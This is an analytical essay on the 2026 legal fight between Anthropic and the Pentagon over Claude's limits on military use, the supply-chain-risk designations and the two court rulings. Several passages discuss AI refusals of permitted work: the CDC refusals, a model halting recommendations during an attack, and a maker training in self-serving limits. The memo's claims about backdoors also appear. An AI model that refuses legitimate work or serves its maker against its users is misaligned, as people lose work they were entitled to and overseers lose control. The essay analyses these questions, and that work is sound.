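Under both Directive 3000.09 and the Red Cross proposal, governments set the limits on weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to keep two limits of its own by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". When Anthropic would not agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

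### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

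That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped all but those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

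On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The day after, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

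The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and much of the litigation depends on the difference.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
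| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures in her case within three weeks, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered that challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

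### Contract terms and trained behaviour

Anthropic limits the use of Claude partly by contract and partly by training. Contract terms bind only people, so Claude Gov would work as usual if an officer used it for something Anthropic's policy forbade. According to Lin's order, Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Asked in June about the strike on the school in Minab, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

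A trained limit makes the model itself decline certain requests, whoever makes them. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A buyer can predict the effect of a ban on nerve agents fairly well, but would find it much harder to predict how a model will apply a general principle to an unusual request.

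Suppose the air base with the drone-detecting radar buys a language model that combines data from the radar, camera and flight schedule and recommends which contacts to engage. The supplier's contract forbids its use in "fully autonomous weapons". Expecting a large attack, the commander wants to replace the operator's button with a countdown that the operator can cancel. The launcher would then count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but "fully autonomous" in the contract might mean only weapons that nobody supervises. The software would run under either reading, but there is a danger that lawyers would argue for weeks about whether the base may connect it.

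A limit trained into the model might cause it to stop making recommendations once it received instructions about the countdown. The base could choose another product if that happened in a test, but if it happened only during an attack, with drones eight seconds away, the crew would have no time to find out why.

A milder case occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A launcher crew can't wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can.

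The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use. These tests should expose common refusals, but rare ones are hard to rule out. By the same arithmetic as for the radar's classifier, showing that a model refuses fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic requests without a refusal.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

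The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that Claude might contain "backdoors". Anthropic produced evidence that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

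The government's remaining concern was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it said might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that this fear would have applied even if Anthropic had signed the contract, so the refusal to sign could not explain the punishment. This is a good point but not a complete answer, because a company that had accepted the terms would have had less reason to alter the model.

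Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that section 3252 did not cover a company that openly insisted on its contract terms, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

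### Katsas's majority opinion

The D.C. Circuit case concerned section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's report on Anthropic's later petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse a task, however good the company's reasons. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

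The rest of his argument on the statute connects the two kinds of limit:

1. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude.
2. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
3. Anthropic could therefore turn a contractual restriction into a trained one in a later model.
4. The two sides had already disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular military operation.
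5. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task it considered both permitted and necessary.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's example of a "critical defense system" that might "fail to engage".

The third step is the strongest part of this reasoning because it doesn't depend on a backdoor and it explains why a purely contractual limit might worry an engineer as well as a lawyer. The evidence for the second and fourth steps is thinner. The health agency's refusals came from the commercial model. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says media reports in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's account, the dispute began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told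 the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. But the majority asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, which is easier to show than that the conclusion was right.

At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude's general unpredictability adds little to the case for the label, because the same description fits the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

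Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept trying to expand its use of Claude. The Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. He acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent" language but thought the announcement was mainly about the contract.

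The two courts can both be right about the statutes, since only one of the laws requires an adversary. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. Their views on speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin and Katsas looked at largely the same weeks of negotiation, but Lin saw punishment for public criticism and Katsas saw a failed contract.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

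Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought section 4713 did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free-speech question. She argued that Congress passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to stop an American company from openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk reported.

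Her worry about the law's breadth seems justified, because every software company arranges or controls how its product works, even if only by requiring a password. Katsas's supporters can answer that the defense secretary must also find the ban necessary for national security and conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Those conditions narrow the law, but they protect a supplier only if judges examine the secretary's findings closely. Buying from another company seems an obvious less intrusive measure, but it would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply to the Pentagon.

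Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, warning that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

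Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The article also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. That use weakens the claim that Claude was too dangerous to use, though a military may need months to replace software it depends on.

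### What other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to supply models for GenAI.mil. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for new contracts.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost its largest military customer, so his description is weak evidence of what the layer does. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which also supply the Pentagon, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity.

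| Supplier | Known position on military use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most lawful uses, but no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | A Pentagon deal without the limits Anthropic had sought, reportedly with a technical "safety layer" |
| Google and xAI | Models for GenAI.mil, for which the Pentagon demanded all lawful uses from Anthropic |

A company can accept "all lawful uses" and still supply a model that refuses some lawful requests. The large AI companies all train their models to refuse some things, and a technical safety layer could also block a request at a bad moment. If Katsas's reading of "manipulate" is right, it covers those companies too, and the Pentagon would have to ask each of them what its model refuses, whatever the contract permits.

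### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the law and direct the armed forces, but they can't elect or remove Anthropic's executives. A military that buys from ten companies could also face ten sets of limits, any of which a new owner or chief executive could change. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

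Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but for a commander it could be worse than a flat ban, because a plan would depend on whether someone at the company answered and agreed. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in military decisions.

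Michael sometimes overstated Anthropic's restrictions. He told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but RedState reports that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms that apply to some contractors. If so, the Pentagon had a real problem with its suppliers, but a narrower one than he described.

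### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its first argument was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic's engineers best understood the model's capabilities and unusual failures. Similarly, a manufacturer can warn that a vehicle cannot safely tow more than two tonnes because it knows more about the brakes than the buyer does, even if the buyer knows far more about the journey.

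The comparison holds only while the stated limit is accurate. If a later model passed suitable tests, the reliability argument would no longer support a ban on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could also fairly say that its own testers should judge the evidence, because it can test a model in realistic military conditions that a commercial supplier may never see.

The argument about surveillance will not weaken as models improve. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could lawfully buy separate sets of location records, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed history of nearly everyone in a city. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law does not cover combining the records. The Pentagon would answer that Congress should fill the gap. Legislation is the better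 long-term solution, but the need for it is no reason for the supplier to assist with the surveillance in the meantime.

Anthropic also claimed the ordinary freedom to decline a sale. Google used that freedom when it left Project Maven in 2018. Amodei offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, so the military would not have lost AI altogether. But the freedom means less if refusing one contract endangers a company's other business. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. An article in Lawfare concedes that Claude raises real questions about a vendor's reliability, but finds that Hegseth's response went beyond what the law allowed.

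### Subordinate to whom?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whose authority should limit an AI system, though neither wanted one that chose its own goals. The demands of the operator, the state, the law and the maker are usually compatible, and they conflict only when an order is unlawful or a limit is disputed. For example, a commander might tell an AI planning assistant to prepare an attack on a house, knowing that the fighters inside have surrendered and that killing them would therefore be a war crime.

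An assistant subordinate to the operator would prepare the attack. The safeguard would be other people, since soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. But the assistant may have replaced some of those people. When an order passed through two analysts and a planner, each of them could object. If the assistant does all their work, the order may reach only the pilot, who cannot see inside the house.

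An assistant subordinate to the state would obey a commander only within the authority granted by the commander's superiors. It might require a military lawyer's approval before acting, which could stop a rogue officer but would not stop an unlawful policy set at the top. Under a standard of "all lawful uses", an assistant would mostly obey the state rather than the law, because government lawyers decide what is lawful before an operation, often in secret, and a court might not correct them until after people have died.

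An assistant subordinate to the law itself would refuse this order whoever gave it. But as with Arkin's ethical governor, somebody would have to encode an interpretation of the law, and the assistant would need accurate facts. The commander could withhold news of the surrender, or an enemy could plant false reports of one so that the assistant refused a lawful attack.

If the maker has final authority over the model's limits, the result depends on what the maker thought to forbid. Anthropic's two red lines would not cover this attack, because a person chose the target and nobody spied on Americans. A trained principle about avoiding harm might still stop it, but it might also block a lawful attack on a similar house. A maker could also train in limits that serve its own interests, perhaps by making the model less helpful to a government investigating the company.

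None of these authorities is enough alone. The most defensible arrangement puts the operator under the state and the state under the law, and treats the maker's limits as conditions of sale. The maker must disclose those limits, keep them stable for the life of the contract and let the buyer test them. A government can then refuse to buy, but it can't claim that the maker deceived it. Anthropic's two contractual limits met that standard fairly well, because the company had stated them openly from the start. Claude's trained principles meet it less well, because nobody can list in advance every request they will lead Claude to refuse.

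The harm a refusal can do also depends on what the AI is used for. If a planning assistant declines to prepare the attack on the house, the commander's staff can still prepare it by hand. That might take an hour, during which somebody could learn of the surrender and object. If a ship's defence system refuses to fire at a missile ten seconds away, the crew may die before anyone can take over. Trained refusals are therefore much easier to justify in planning than in last-second defence, where people need to agree on the limits before the crew switches the system on.
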